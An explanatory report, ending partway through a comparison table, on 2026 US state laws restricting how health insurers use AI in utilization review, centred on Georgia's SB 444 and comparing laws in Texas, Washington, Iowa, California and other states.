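# State laws limiting AI in health insurance decisions: Georgia's SB 444 and the other laws of 2026

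## How health insurers review care, and where AI comes in

Health insurers in the United States check whether care is medically necessary, often before the patient receives it, in a process called utilization review. Insurers have long automated parts of this process with simple rules, and many now also use artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that learns patterns from past cases or processes written language. In 2026 at least seven states (Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington) enacted laws on how insurers may use AI when deciding whether to cover or pay for care. Most of these laws let insurers use software to assist reviewers and approve requests but require a clinician to be involved in any denial. Georgia's SB 444, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is a short example of such a law.

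### One request from start to finish

Suppose a surgeon wants to fuse two vertebrae in a patient's lower back. The patient's plan requires prior authorization, which means the insurer decides before the operation whether to cover it. The surgeon's office sends in a billing code, scans and treatment notes, sometimes with the help of its own AI tools. Some of this paperwork still goes by fax. Federal rules require electronic links for these requests by January 2027, and CAQH, an organization that tracks the health industry's paperwork, found that 63 percent of medical plans were still building theirs.

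The insurer's computers first check that the patient has coverage, that the plan covers spinal fusion and that the file is complete. They may then compare the file with the plan's criteria for medical necessity, which determine whether the patient's condition calls for the operation. These might include months of pain, a scan that shows instability and a failed course of physical therapy. The insurers' trade association, AHIP (2025), reports that plans build their prior authorization programs on clinical literature and professional guidelines. This is the industry's own account, from a survey whose commercial-market responses came from 32 plans with about half of national commercial enrollment. If the file clearly meets the criteria, the system can approve the operation immediately.

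Otherwise, a nurse usually checks the records against the criteria and can approve the request or ask the surgeon for anything missing. If the nurse thinks the case doesn't meet the criteria, the nurse normally passes it to a physician who works for the insurer, and that physician may talk to the surgeon before deciding. Some states require this review to involve a "clinical peer", a health professional qualified in the relevant field, though each state defines the term itself. A refusal by the physician is legally called an adverse determination, a term that also covers decisions to reduce or end coverage.

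*Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from the health policy organization KFF, compiles figures that the largest insurers had to post for 2025. Insurers took a median of about one day to answer a standard prior authorization request, while the legal limits were 14 or 15 days. They denied 12 percent of standard requests in Medicare Advantage (private plans that provide Medicare benefits), 14 percent in Medicaid managed care and 18 percent in the federally run Marketplace, where people buy their own coverage. KFF thinks that technology, including AI, probably explains part of the speed, but the figures cannot confirm this because insurers do not have to report which answers came from software.

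The patient or the surgeon can first contest a denial through an internal appeal to the insurer. If the insurer upholds its decision, people with private coverage can ask for an external review by an independent body. Medicare Advantage plans must automatically send denials they uphold to an outside reviewer. In 2025, insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care and 43 percent in the Marketplace. Few patients appeal, so these overturn rates do not measure the share of all denials that were wrong. An insurer can also reverse a denial simply because a missing document arrived.

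The insurer may continue to review care after it approves the operation. While the patient recovers in a hospital or nursing facility, the insurer may check whether more days there are necessary. This is called concurrent review. After the hospital sends its bill, the insurer reviews the claim and may refuse to pay it or may downcode it, which means paying for a cheaper service than the one the hospital billed.

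At each of these stages, an insurer can refuse on medical grounds, such as that the patient has not yet tried physical therapy, or on administrative grounds, such as that the policy has lapsed or the plan excludes the procedure. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that almost all the state laws on AI in this field concern utilization review and do not necessarily cover refusals that involve no judgment of medical necessity. A state that bars insurers from using software to find an operation medically unnecessary might therefore still let them use it to reject a claim because the policy has lapsed.

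States regulate the coverage that insurance companies sell to individuals and employers. Some private employers instead pay claims themselves, and a 1974 federal law, ERISA, exempts these self-insured plans from most state insurance law. Federal rules govern Medicare Advantage, and the federal government and the states jointly oversee Medicaid.

### What each kind of software can decide

"AI" in this debate covers tools that work in quite different ways. Insurers gave some of the most concrete descriptions of these tools in their answers to a survey by state regulators. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the regulators' joint body, published the results as *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*.

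The oldest tools follow fixed rules. A programmer can set the system to approve a request if the diagnosis, scan and earlier treatment match a list, or to reject a claim if the plan excludes the billing code. Insurers can use such rules to approve or deny both at the screening stage and when the bill comes in. These rules can harm many people even without machine learning. KFF describes a case, not necessarily involving AI, in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without reviewing each one for medical necessity. The company agreed to a settlement that created a fund for enrollees.

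Predictive models replace the written rule with a statistical one. Developers train the model on past requests and reviewers' decisions about them, and the model then estimates the probability that a new request meets the test of medical necessity. One insurer in the survey described a tool from the vendor Cohere this way, and said it approves a request when the probability passes a set threshold. With a threshold of, say, 0.95, a spinal fusion that scored 0.97 would be approved at once and one that scored 0.80 would go to a nurse. Several insurers told NAIC that their vendors are allowed to automate only approvals, and one wrote that the intent of its model was "NOT to deny authorizations." It would be technically possible to use the same score to reject every request below 0.20, but company policy or law prevents this. In concurrent review, a forecast of how long a patient will need care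 can act as a recommendation to whoever decides on the next week of coverage.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, handle the paperwork. They can turn faxed pages into data, find the dates of physical therapy in a long file, summarize the case for the nurse or physician and draft the outgoing letter. In this role they support or recommend decisions. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reviewed what vendors offer online and found that tools for insurers often go further, determining whether a patient meets the requirements and generating a recommendation along with the correspondence.

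Insurers chain these tools together. According to the description of Cohere's product, software extracts clinical details from documents and sends them to both approval rules and human reviewers. If the software misses the physical therapy, the rule will not approve the fusion, and the nurse may start from an incomplete summary. The request is then more likely to fail, even though no program has denied it. This complicates any legal distinction between software that assists and software that decides.

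### What insurers told regulators

The survey went out on 31 October 2024, with answers due by 22 January 2025. Sixteen states ran it under their legal power to examine insurers' conduct. Insurers had to respond if they did business in one of those states and either earned more than $250 million in premiums nationwide in 2023 or held a significant share of a surveyed market there. Ninety-three companies answered, and 78 of them (84 percent) used AI for some purpose. The survey's definition of AI excluded fixed rules, the oldest form of automation, but included generalized linear models, a standard statistical method that many people would not call AI.

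The 84 percent covers all uses, from marketing to fraud detection. For the uses relevant here, published accounts of the same survey differ widely. Mello and colleagues write that 37 percent of insurers reported using AI for prior authorization, 44 percent for claims and 56 percent for utilization management. Those percentages match the counts in NAIC's report only if they include insurers that planned to start within a year. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, a regulators' memo by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Humphreys (2025), has different figures, which match the counts if insurers that answered "not applicable" are excluded.

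| Area | In use, of 93 insurers | In use or planned within a year | Share given by Humphreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 18 (19%) | 34 (37%) | 29% |
| Claims | 31 (33%) | 41 (44%) | 62% |
| Utilization, severity and quality management | 42 (45%) | 52 (56%) | 70% |

More detailed answers are available for the 76 companies that sell major medical policies to individuals. Of these, 52 (68 percent) were using, planning to use or exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and 29 had it in production. The figure of 29 is hard to reconcile with the table, where only 18 of all 93 companies had AI in production for prior authorization of any kind. The true share of companies with AI in production for prior authorization was probably between a fifth and two fifths at the time.

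The numbers are much smaller for denials. Nine of the 76 companies (12 percent) used AI to review requests for denial, planned to, or were exploring it. Five of the nine were still at the research stage, which leaves four with a working system. The executive summary of the NAIC report nonetheless gives 12 percent as the share of companies that "use AI for denying prior authorizations." It is also unclear whether the four systems issued refusals themselves or flagged files for a physician, since "review for denial" could mean either.

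KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a report for Kansas lawmakers, cites a survey in which 71 percent of companies in the individual market used or were considering AI in "utilization management." This is the highest figure in circulation, but the survey used the term very broadly. Of the 54 companies behind the figure, 42 named preventing hospital readmissions and 39 named wellness activities. Only 24 named review before care, 24 review after care, 18 downcoding and 14 concurrent review. So about a third of the insurers in this market used AI to judge requests in advance or were still considering it.

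Regulators also asked companies what share of their algorithms run without human intervention. Of 84 companies, 54 answered none, 21 answered 5 percent, and two answered 75 percent. These are shares of algorithms across the whole business. A single automatic approval model can handle a large number of requests, so a company that answered 5 percent may still automate a large part of its decisions.

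Only 11 of the 48 companies that responded (23 percent) told doctors how and when they or their vendors used AI. Some insurers may not know much about the AI their vendors use. One asked its vendor eviCore what type of model its prior authorization program used and received no answer.

Most of the 84 companies reported testing their models: 69 (82 percent) documented the accuracy of the results, 59 (70 percent) tested their data for bias, and 63 (75 percent) tested the results for bias. The testing they described varied widely. One company compared its model's errors with what later happened to patients, by age, race and gender, while another wrote only that it used an "industry standard approach." The answers were self-reported, though companies were probably more candid because the sixteen states had agreed not to use the answers to judge whether a company complied with the law.

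The survey is now nearly two years old, and the language models that insurers named in it, such as versions of GPT-4, are several generations behind. DataSpring's *2025 CAQH Index Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chartbook Module* summarizes a newer industry survey, which found that nearly 60 percent of medical plans used AI in 2025. Participating plans cover 63 percent of insured people, according to AJMC (2026), a managed care journal. The lower total doesn't indicate that AI use fell, because the two surveys drew on different samples and the regulators defined AI so broadly. More than two-thirds of medical plans reportedly used AI for prior authorization. Since fewer than 60 percent used AI at all, that figure must refer only to plans that use AI, which makes it roughly 40 percent of all plans. About a third used AI for claims payments, AJMC's *Artificial Intelligence Grows Across Health Care,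 Led by Administrative Processes* (2026) reported, presumably on the same base.

Regulators have since moved from questionnaires toward examining insurers' systems. *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*, by Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues, describes a trial of a common evaluation tool, scheduled for March to September 2026.

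## What Georgia's SB 444 says

Georgia's *Senate Bill 444* adds one section to Chapter 46 of the state's insurance code, which regulates companies that conduct utilization reviews. From 1 January 2027, an insurer's software may assist with any part of a review and may approve care without a human, but it may not send a patient a denial until a person has reviewed the case and a clinical peer has taken part in the review.

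### The clauses in order

SB 444 defines "artificial intelligence" as a machine-based system that works toward objectives set by people and can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments." This covers a model that estimates whether a request meets the plan's criteria. It probably also covers older programs that follow fixed rules, since they make decisions too. The act defines an "artificial intelligence system" as one that takes in text, images or other information and imitates a human cognitive process such as reasoning or predicting. A language model that summarizes a surgeon's notes would fit. The act also refers to "other software tools" but does not define them.

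Subsection (b) lets review companies use all of these if the tools are part of a utilization review plan that complies with Chapter 46 and the Insurance Commissioner's rules. The plan describes a company's criteria, procedures and appeals. The company files the plan with the Commissioner when applying for the certificate it needs to operate.

Subsection (c) lets the software take over routine work, cut paperwork, "participate in decision-making processes" and do anything else the law allows. An insurer may therefore let a model score a spinal fusion request and recommend denying it. But the software "shall not issue an adverse determination to a patient until a natural person" has conducted a utilization review, and a clinical peer must participate in that review. The last sentence forbids software to supersede the peer's judgment.

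These clauses depend on definitions elsewhere in Chapter 46, which the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 80* rewrote in 2021. Only a refusal to authorize care on grounds of medical necessity counts as an adverse determination, so SB 444 does not cover administrative refusals, such as one for a lapsed policy. The act probably does not cover downcoding either, because the insurer is paying less for a service rather than refusing to authorize it.

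A clinical peer must be in active practice in the same specialty as the treating provider or a similar one, typically manage the condition, and have experience providing the treatment. For the spinal fusion, the peer would have to be a practicing spine surgeon or a practicing doctor in a similar specialty. A retired internist on the insurer's staff would not qualify. The peer can be licensed in any state.

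The person who conducts the review need not be the peer. The act describes this person as "qualifying as a private review agent or a utilization review entity," which is awkward wording because those terms mostly refer to companies. Chapter 46 lets employees of a certified company review care without their own certificates, so a nurse who works for a certified insurer would presumably qualify.

### How "solely" dropped out of the rule

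The act's title still states that coverage decisions "shall not be based solely on" AI, but the section the act adds to the code contains no such rule. The mismatch arose while the bill was moving through the legislature.

Kay Kirkpatrick, a Republican state senator and retired orthopedic surgeon, introduced the bill on 2 February 2026 with three other Republicans and one Democrat. She had also led the 2021 rewrite of Chapter 46. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia lawmakers eye AI laws amid warnings from the White House* (2026), she said insurers can use AI "all they want to approve medical claims," but she wanted a human involved in denials. President Trump had threatened in December to withhold broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws, and Kirkpatrick said she had checked that his administration was comfortable with the bill.

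The Senate passed SB 444 as introduced, 49 to 0, on 11 February. Under that version, AI could not be the only basis for an adverse determination or supersede the clinical peer's judgment. An earlier Georgia bill, HB 887, would similarly have barred coverage decisions based solely on AI and required review by someone with authority to override it, according to Government Technology's *Georgia joins list of states looking to limit AI in health decisions*.

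A House committee then replaced the text. The House passed the new version 166 to 0 on 19 March, and the Senate accepted it 47 to 0 on 25 March, according to PolicyRisk's *Georgia SB 444*. The bill became law as Act 411 on 5 May, according to BillTrack50's *GA SB444*.

The final text regulates the order of steps by requiring a clinical peer to take part before a denial goes out. Under the Senate's text, an insurer could have argued that the software wasn't the sole basis for a denial if a nurse's note accompanied its score. The final text rules out that argument, but it also removes one that patients could have used. If a peer merely clicked "agree," a patient could have claimed under the Senate's text that the software was still the only real basis for the denial. Under the final text, the software's analysis can supply all the reasoning as long as the required review takes place.

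The House also narrowed the bar on issuing denials from "such systems and tools" to "such systems." An insurer might argue that a simple rules program is a tool rather than a system and can therefore issue denials, but this looks weak because the act defines AI itself as a machine-based system that makes decisions. An insurer could also claim that, because the bar refers to denials issued "to a patient," a notice sent only to the surgeon's office isn't covered. Chapter 46 requires a liberal reading that promotes consumer protection, which counts against both arguments.

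### Participating is not approving

Some summaries describe the law as stricter than it is. Hoodline's *Georgia Pols Tell Insurers No More Robot Only Care Denials* (2026) reported in March that a clinician would have to "sign off" on a denial, which neither the Senate's text nor the final text requires. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution wrote that the bill would ensure a human decides whether insurance covers a procedure, but the bill allows software to approve a procedure alone. The National Law Review correctly reports that the peer "participates."

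Another bill from the same session, the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1236*, contained an approval rule. It would have barred insurers from making an adverse determination "unless such determination is agreed to" by a clinical peer licensed in Georgia. Georgians for Healthy Future's *Strengthening Utilization Review for Medical Necessity*, a consumer group's analysis of the bill, treated the peer's agreement as a meaningful check beyond participation in a discussion. LegiList's *HB 1236* lists a favorable committee report on 24 February as the bill's last recorded action. The bill lapsed when the legislature adjourned on 2 April, a date given in the Judicial Council of Georgia's *Weekly Legislative Report* (2026). Lawmakers therefore had clear wording for an approval rule and enacted something else, though this doesn't prove that they rejected such a rule.

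The ban on superseding the peer's judgment only partly fills the gap. If the peer thinks the spinal fusion is necessary and the model recommends denial, the insurer cannot let the model's recommendation prevail. But the ban applies only to software, and nothing in SB 444 stops a human medical director from overruling the peer and denying the request.

### The older rules around the act

Since January 2022, Chapter 46 has required a clinical peer to "evaluate the clinical appropriateness" of adverse determinations, whether or not an insurer uses software, but it does not specify when the evaluation must happen. SB 444 makes clear that when AI is involved, the peer must take part before the patient receives the denial. It also expressly permits insurers to use AI, which Chapter 46 had not mentioned.

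Insurers must also try to talk to the treating provider before they deny care. Under the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 197*, in force since January 2026, they can meet this requirement by contacting the provider, running a callback system or offering a website where the provider can schedule a conversation. The provider must be able to discuss the plan of treatment with a clinical peer trained in a related specialty.

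The insurer must decide a standard request within seven calendar days of receiving the necessary information, and an urgent one within 72 hours. If it misses the deadline or breaks another requirement of Chapter 46 while reviewing a service, the service is automatically authorized. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 602*, a 2026 proposal for wider changes, reprints this rule as existing law. Because SB 444 is part of Chapter 46, the rule should also apply to violations of SB 444.

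SB 444 makes an exception for trivial violations that are unlikely to harm the patient. To qualify, the insurer must show that it had good cause or that the matter was beyond its control, and that the violation occurred during a good-faith exchange of information.

### Three versions of the spinal fusion request

The software may approve the operation alone if it is part of a compliant review plan, because SB 444 restricts only adverse determinations. Qualified health professionals must oversee the insurer's review program, but none of them has to look at this request. If the surgeon operates within 45 business days, the insurer cannot revoke the approval except for reasons such as fraud, a billing error or loss of coverage, so a model that approves too readily costs the insurer money.

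**The software recommends denial and a peer agrees within seconds.** Suppose a nurse opens the case and a practicing spine surgeon working for the insurer clicks "agree" after glancing at the software's summary. This probably satisfies SB 444. A person conducted the review, a peer participated, and the software did not supersede the peer's judgment, because the peer agreed with it. The act sets no minimum review time and does not require the peer to open the patient's records.

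The patient's better argument comes from the 2021 law. It is hard to call a glance at a summary an evaluation of clinical appropriateness, and the insurer must also have tried to reach the treating surgeon. Even so, Chapter 46 is much more specific about appeals. The reviewer must consider all known clinical aspects of the case, including the records the provider has sent, and must not have been directly involved in the denial. The legislature did not write similar instructions for the first denial.

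If the software sends the denial before any review, it violates SB 444, and a review by a peer the next day would not cure the violation because the act requires the review to come first. The patient could argue that the operation is automatically authorized. The insurer might reply that the early letter did no harm because a peer would have denied the request anyway. It would still have to show good cause or circumstances beyond its control, which would be difficult if it had set up the software to send denials this way.

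A patient might have trouble telling whether software alone issued a denial, because the letter could look the same as one that followed a full review.

### What the act leaves out

SB 444 does not require insurers to disclose that AI was used in a decision. It also does not require them to test their software for errors or bias, have it audited, record how long peers spend on cases, or report how many denials began with an AI recommendation. The law sets no penalty of its own.

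Chapter 46 fills some of these gaps. When an insurer denies care, it must give the provider its reasons and the clinical criteria it used. It must also publish figures on approvals, denials, appeals and response times. Neither disclosure has to show whether software was involved or who the peer was. SB 602 proposed that denial notices identify the reviewing physician and list their specialty and board certification.

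The Commissioner can investigate review companies, order them to stop unlawful practices and demand any reports needed to check compliance. Under the Georgia Office of Commissioner of Insurance's *Certification of Private Review Agents*, the office can suspend or revoke a company's certificate, and companies must submit an analysis of complaints every year. For Medicaid managed care plans, the state's Department of Community Health enforces Chapter 46 instead.

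Georgia's general insurance code sets the fines. Justia's *2018 Georgia Code* (2018) gives a maximum of $2,000 per violation, or $5,000 if the company knew or should have known it was breaking the law. These amounts probably still apply, since Counsel Stack's *Georgia § 33-2-24* (2026) lists no amendment to that section after 2014. For one patient, automatic authorization of a spinal fusion would probably cost the insurer more than the fine. But if a system sent out 1,000 unlawful denials, the fines could reach $2 million, or $5 million at the higher maximum.

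A 2026 bill, HB 1262, would have raised these limits to $10,000 and $25,000, according to BillTrack50. It passed the House, but the last action listed in BillSponsor's *Georgia House Bill 1262* was referral to a Senate committee on 3 March. A broader insurance law, the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1344*, did pass. It takes effect on the same day as SB 444, according to Rabb (2026) in *Georgia's 'Strongest Insurance Bill' Kicks in Jan. 1 With Changes on Images*. It raises the maximum fines for unfair or deceptive insurance practices to $5,000 and $25,000 but appears to leave the general fines unchanged. The higher fines would therefore apply to an unlawful AI denial only if it also counted as an unfair or deceptive practice.

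The Commissioner could settle some of the open questions by regulation, because Chapter 46 lets the office write rules to carry it out. A rule could define what a peer must do to "participate," or require companies to keep a record of each review. The office's published rules for review companies do not mention AI, but they require a company to report changes to its filed information within 60 days. An insurer that adds AI to its review plan should therefore have to notify the Commissioner.

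## The other state laws and what each requires

Most other states have a sole-basis rule, which prohibits insurers from denying a claim or request based only on AI output, whereas Georgia's SB 444 regulates the order of steps in a review. Many of these states also regulate who makes the decision, what information the software uses and whom the insurer must tell.

### The laws of 2024 and 2025

California and Illinois passed the earliest of these laws in 2024. Illinois's law concerns automated processes in utilization review. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on 1 January 2025, and later laws repeat much of it.

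According to KLRD, SB 1120 bars insurers from using AI, algorithms or similar tools as the sole means to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed provider competent in the clinical issues can make the final decision on medical necessity. The rules apply before, during and after treatment, so they protect a patient whose insurer wants to stop paying for a hospital stay as well as one waiting for an operation.

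SB 1120 also requires the software to base its decisions on the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Insurers must apply it fairly and review its accuracy periodically, and state agencies may inspect it. Suppose a model has learned that patients usually leave a nursing facility 14 days after a spinal fusion, and it recommends ending coverage on day 15 for a patient who has a wound infection. Under a rule like California's, the recommendation must also take account of the infection. Developers can still train models on data from past patients. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a summary from a company that runs health insurance conferences, traces the requirement to consider each patient's circumstances to federal Medicare Advantage rules that took effect in 2024.

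Four more states passed laws in 2025. Nebraska's LB 77, part of a larger reform of prior authorization, is the most similar to California's. It forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. It also requires them to disclose their use of AI to providers and enrollees and on a public website.

Maryland's HB 820 sets conditions on the software used by health plans, the companies that manage drug benefits for them, and private review agents. The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) lists these conditions: the software must use the patient's individual history, must not discriminate and must not replace the judgment of health care providers. The law does not define how much a reviewer can rely on a recommendation before the software has in effect replaced the reviewer's judgment. Insurers must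 tell the state every quarter whether they used AI or other software in making adverse decisions.

Arizona's HB 2175 started as a bill about AI in claims decisions, but lawmakers broadened it to cover any kind of advice. Before a health plan denies a claim as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on recommendations from any other source, such as a model, a nurse or an outside vendor. The rule therefore covers an old rules program whether or not it counts as AI. But it doesn't require plans to tell patients or regulators which denials involved software.

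### Why Texas is stricter

Texas's law also began as a sole-basis rule. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, as Senator Schwertner introduced it in January 2025, would have stopped insurers from relying on AI alone to "wholly or partly deny, delay, or modify" care. A Senate committee's later and much broader version, *S.B. No. 815* (2025), barred any automated system from suggesting, recommending or assisting in an adverse determination. It also required insurers to tell patients and doctors whether they had used AI in any part of the claims process.

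The final Texas act is narrower than the committee's version but stricter than the original bill. It forbids a company that reviews care from using an automated decision system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination." The phrase "wholly or partly" now describes how much of the decision the software makes, whereas in the original bill it described how much care the insurer refused. Under a sole-basis rule, an insurer can defend a denial by showing that a person made a real contribution to the decision, but in Texas it must also show that the software did not make part of it.

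The act defines an "automated decision system" as any algorithm that uses data-based analytics to make, suggest or recommend decisions, whether or not it learns from data. Even a fixed rule that rejects every spinal fusion request for a patient who hasn't had six weeks of physical therapy would probably qualify.

It is unclear whether a physician in Texas may deny care after reading a model's recommendation. An insurer could argue that lawmakers meant to allow advice because they removed the words "suggest," "recommend" and "assist" from the ban. A patient could answer that "partly" must forbid something short of a fully automated denial. The act also expressly permits algorithms for "administrative support or fraud-detection functions," an exception lawmakers would hardly have needed if software could assist with everything. Both arguments have merit. An insurer can probably use software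 to sort the file and find the scans, but it takes a serious legal risk if it cites a model's score among its reasons for a denial.

The ban on AI covers adverse determinations, so software may still approve care. KLRD's summary overstates the ban by saying that insurers may use AI only for administrative support or fraud detection. The final act drops both the first bill's limits on delaying or modifying care and the committee's disclosure rule, but it lets the insurance commissioner audit a company's use of these systems at any time. Denial letters must now describe the screening criteria and give their source, whereas previously either was enough. These rules apply to plans that insurers issue or renew from 1 January 2026.

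### Washington

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) passed both chambers without a vote against it and took effect on 11 June 2026. It allows only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional working within their scope of practice to deny a prior authorization request on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer must consider the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Georgia's SB 444 has no comparable list of what the reviewer must consider.

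Under the act, AI also may not be "the sole means used to deny, delay, or modify health care ..." and algorithms may approve requests but may not deny care as medically unnecessary "without human review." The act defines AI as machine learning and related technologies, which excludes a fixed rule about physical therapy. But such a rule is presumably an algorithm, so it can't issue such a denial by itself either.

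Washington also repeats most of California's requirements for AI tools. The AI must use the patient's history and circumstances and may not base its decision "solely on a group data set." Insurers must review its performance periodically, and the insurance commissioner can audit their policies for using it. The same duties apply when an insurer works through a vendor.

A denial letter must give the credentials, board certifications and specialties of the provider who had clinical oversight of the decision. The letter does not have to mention AI, but larger insurers must report to the state each year what percentage of their denials were "aided by artificial intelligence." The first reports were due by 1 October 2026. The act does not define "aided," so one insurer might count every file that a language model summarized, while another counts only those where a model recommended denial.

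SB 5395 covers state-regulated health plans, plans for public employees and the benefit managers that insurers hire. It excludes Medicaid managed care, though the legislature said it intends to extend the protections there "as soon as feasible." The act also bars insurers from reversing an approval because they have reconsidered whether the care is medically necessary. An insurer that tries to do so owes the provider interest of one percent a month.

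### Iowa

Governor Kim Reynolds signed Iowa's law on 13 May 2026, according to News From The States. The Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* lets a review organization use AI for the initial review of a prior authorization request. If the request depends on medical necessity, the organization may not deny, delay or "downgrade" it based on AI alone. A downgrade means treating an urgent request as a standard one or replacing the service the provider requested with a lower-level one.

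The Iowa act also specifies who must make a denial, but only for requests that providers make on or after 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) gives 1 July 2026 as the act's effective date and no separate date for the reviewer rules. Between those dates, Iowa's new law has a sole-basis rule but no new requirement about who reviews the case.

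In Iowa, from January, only a physician in the same or a similar specialty may deny or downgrade care that another physician requested. This reviewer must hold an Iowa license and be trained to treat the patient's condition. If another kind of provider, such as a physical therapist, requested the care, a clinical peer with relevant experience must make the decision. Georgia only requires the peer to participate in the review.

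The reviewer must sign a written statement of the specific reasons for the denial. The requesting provider, but not the patient, also receives an attestation of the reviewer's qualifications. If the provider asks for a consultation, the organization must arrange one within seven business days of notifying the provider of the denial. A different reviewer must handle any appeal and consider the relevant medical records.

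HF 2635 does not require insurers to disclose or report their use of AI. The audits mentioned in its title are insurers' audits of claims from doctors and hospitals, not checks on software. The reviewer rules cover individual and group health insurance, health maintenance organizations and public employee plans. For Medicaid, the act bans prior authorization for certain cancer screenings and emergencies but does not add the same reviewer rules. The commissioner can impose the state's existing insurance penalties, and can suspend an organization's authority to review care if it repeatedly breaks the rules.

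### Alabama, Colorado and Utah

Alabama's SB 63, which took effect on 1 October 2026, requires that determinations "always be made by a licensed physician or other healthcare professional" (quoted in Dankwa, 2026, *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions*). AI may offer recommendations, which the professional must weigh against the patient's circumstances and the treating provider's advice. Because "determinations" includes approvals as well as denials, the law, read literally, would stop software from approving a request on its own. Georgia, Texas and Washington allow software to do this.

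Alabama also relies on insurers' assurances about their AI instead of examining the tools itself. Every year, insurers must certify to the state's Department of Insurance that their AI does not rely on group data sets or discriminate against groups of subscribers, and that they monitor its accuracy. They must also prominently disclose to policyholders that they use AI in utilization review.

Colorado's HB 1139, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers more types of company. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026), a trade summary, lists insurers, pharmacy benefit managers, private review organizations, managed care entities and companies that administer behavioral health benefits. A qualified professional must review a medical necessity denial before it is issued. AI must use the patient's individual history, and periodic audits must check its accuracy. Manatt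 Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) adds that companies must report their use of AI in utilization review to the state. The law also bars public and private payers from covering psychotherapy performed by an AI system.

Utah's SB 319 also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses nearly the same formula as Arizona's law. A person who denies a request on clinical grounds must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on "recommendations from any other source." The law also sets deadlines for decisions and minimum periods for which approvals of long-term care remain valid.

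Summaries differ on whom Utah's insurers must tell about their use of AI. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) lists the Insurance Department, providers and enrollees, as do RISE and Becker's. According to the National Law Review, insurers must disclose their use of AI to the department and post their preauthorization requirements, including any use of AI in reviews, conspicuously on their websites. The two accounts are consistent if providers and enrollees are meant to find out from the website. In that case, a patient could learn that an insurer uses AI in general, but the insurer would not have to say in a denial letter whether it used AI in that patient's case.

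### Minnesota, the law missing from most lists

Minnesota put its rule in a long commerce bill that also covers virtual currency, fuel standards and gambling, which may be why the lists of 2026 laws from RISE and Becker's omit it. The Minnesota Legislature's *HF4188* (2026) records the governor's approval on 27 May.

Accounts differ on how far the rule restricts AI in denials. Manatt Health describes a ban on using AI alone to deny care, with disclosure to enrollees and the state. The Minnesota Medical Association, a doctors' group that made the measure a priority, describes a rule closer to Texas's law in *Legislative Session Ends with Positive Outcomes for MMA Priorities*. It says insurers can use AI to process claims and approve care but not to deny it, and a provider with the same or similar qualifications "alone must make the call."

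The older law somewhat supports the association's reading. The Minnesota Legislature's *62M.09 Staff and Program Qualifications* (2025) already required a physician to review and make adverse determinations, so a ban on fully automated denials would have added little. The start date is also unclear, since Manatt Health gives 25 August 2026 and Insurify's *Minnesota Moves to Ban AI Decision-Making in Health Insurance Authorizations* gives 1 January 2027.

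### Downcoding and reporting

Illinois and Indiana passed laws in 2026 that address downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a lower level of service than the provider billed after treatment. Suppose the spine surgeon bills for a long follow-up visit because the patient has diabetes and a slow-healing wound. The insurer's software uses only the diagnosis code for back pain, so the insurer pays for a short visit. A rule about denying prior authorization would not help the surgeon, because the patient has already received the care.

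Illinois's SB 3114, the Transparency in Downcoding Act, bars insurers from downcoding a claim on the basis of a diagnosis code alone. Software may flag a claim, according to Becker's, but it may not bypass the billing information submitted with it. A person must make or review every downcoding decision under the American Medical Association's current coding guidelines. Insurers also may not target clinicians who treat complex or chronically ill patients. Manatt Health reports that the act also requires detailed notice and an appeals process. The act exempts workers' compensation and self-insured plans under ERISA, and takes effect on 1 January 2028.

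Indiana's HB 1271 has applied since 1 July 2026. An insurer may not downcode a claim on grounds of medical necessity based solely on an automated tool unless someone has first reviewed the patient's medical record. Silverboard and colleagues write that the reviewer must be a health care professional, but Dankwa describes a "human employee or contractor," which would allow a billing clerk to do the review. Insurers must also disclose when they use AI to downcode a claim or to deny prior authorization. Providers may not use AI to submit claims without human review.

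Maryland's HB 1563, in force since 1 June 2026, adds to the state's earlier law, HB 820. Insurers must report each quarter how many adverse decisions they made, for what types of service, and whether they used AI or other software. Silverboard and colleagues call these requirements new, but the American Medical Association described the quarterly report on AI use as part of HB 820 a year earlier. The larger change may be the commissioner's specific authority to investigate an insurer whose denials rise sharply, particularly denials of emergency department care.

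### The laws side by side

RISE finds four requirements that recur across the states: a clinician with final authority, decisions based on the individual patient, disclosure of AI use, and continuing checks on the tools. The table shows much less agreement. Iowa has strict rules about reviewers but does not require disclosure of AI use, while Nebraska requires disclosure and has a sole-basis rule but does not specify who the reviewer must be. A dash means that the law omits the requirement or that the summaries of the law do not mention it.

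| Law | Start | Who must decide a denial | Sole-basis rule | Individual clinical data | Disclosure of AI use | Audit or reporting | Plans or companies covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | 1 Jan 2025 | Licensed physician or competent licensed provider | Yes | Yes | – | State inspection; periodic review | Health and disability insurers |
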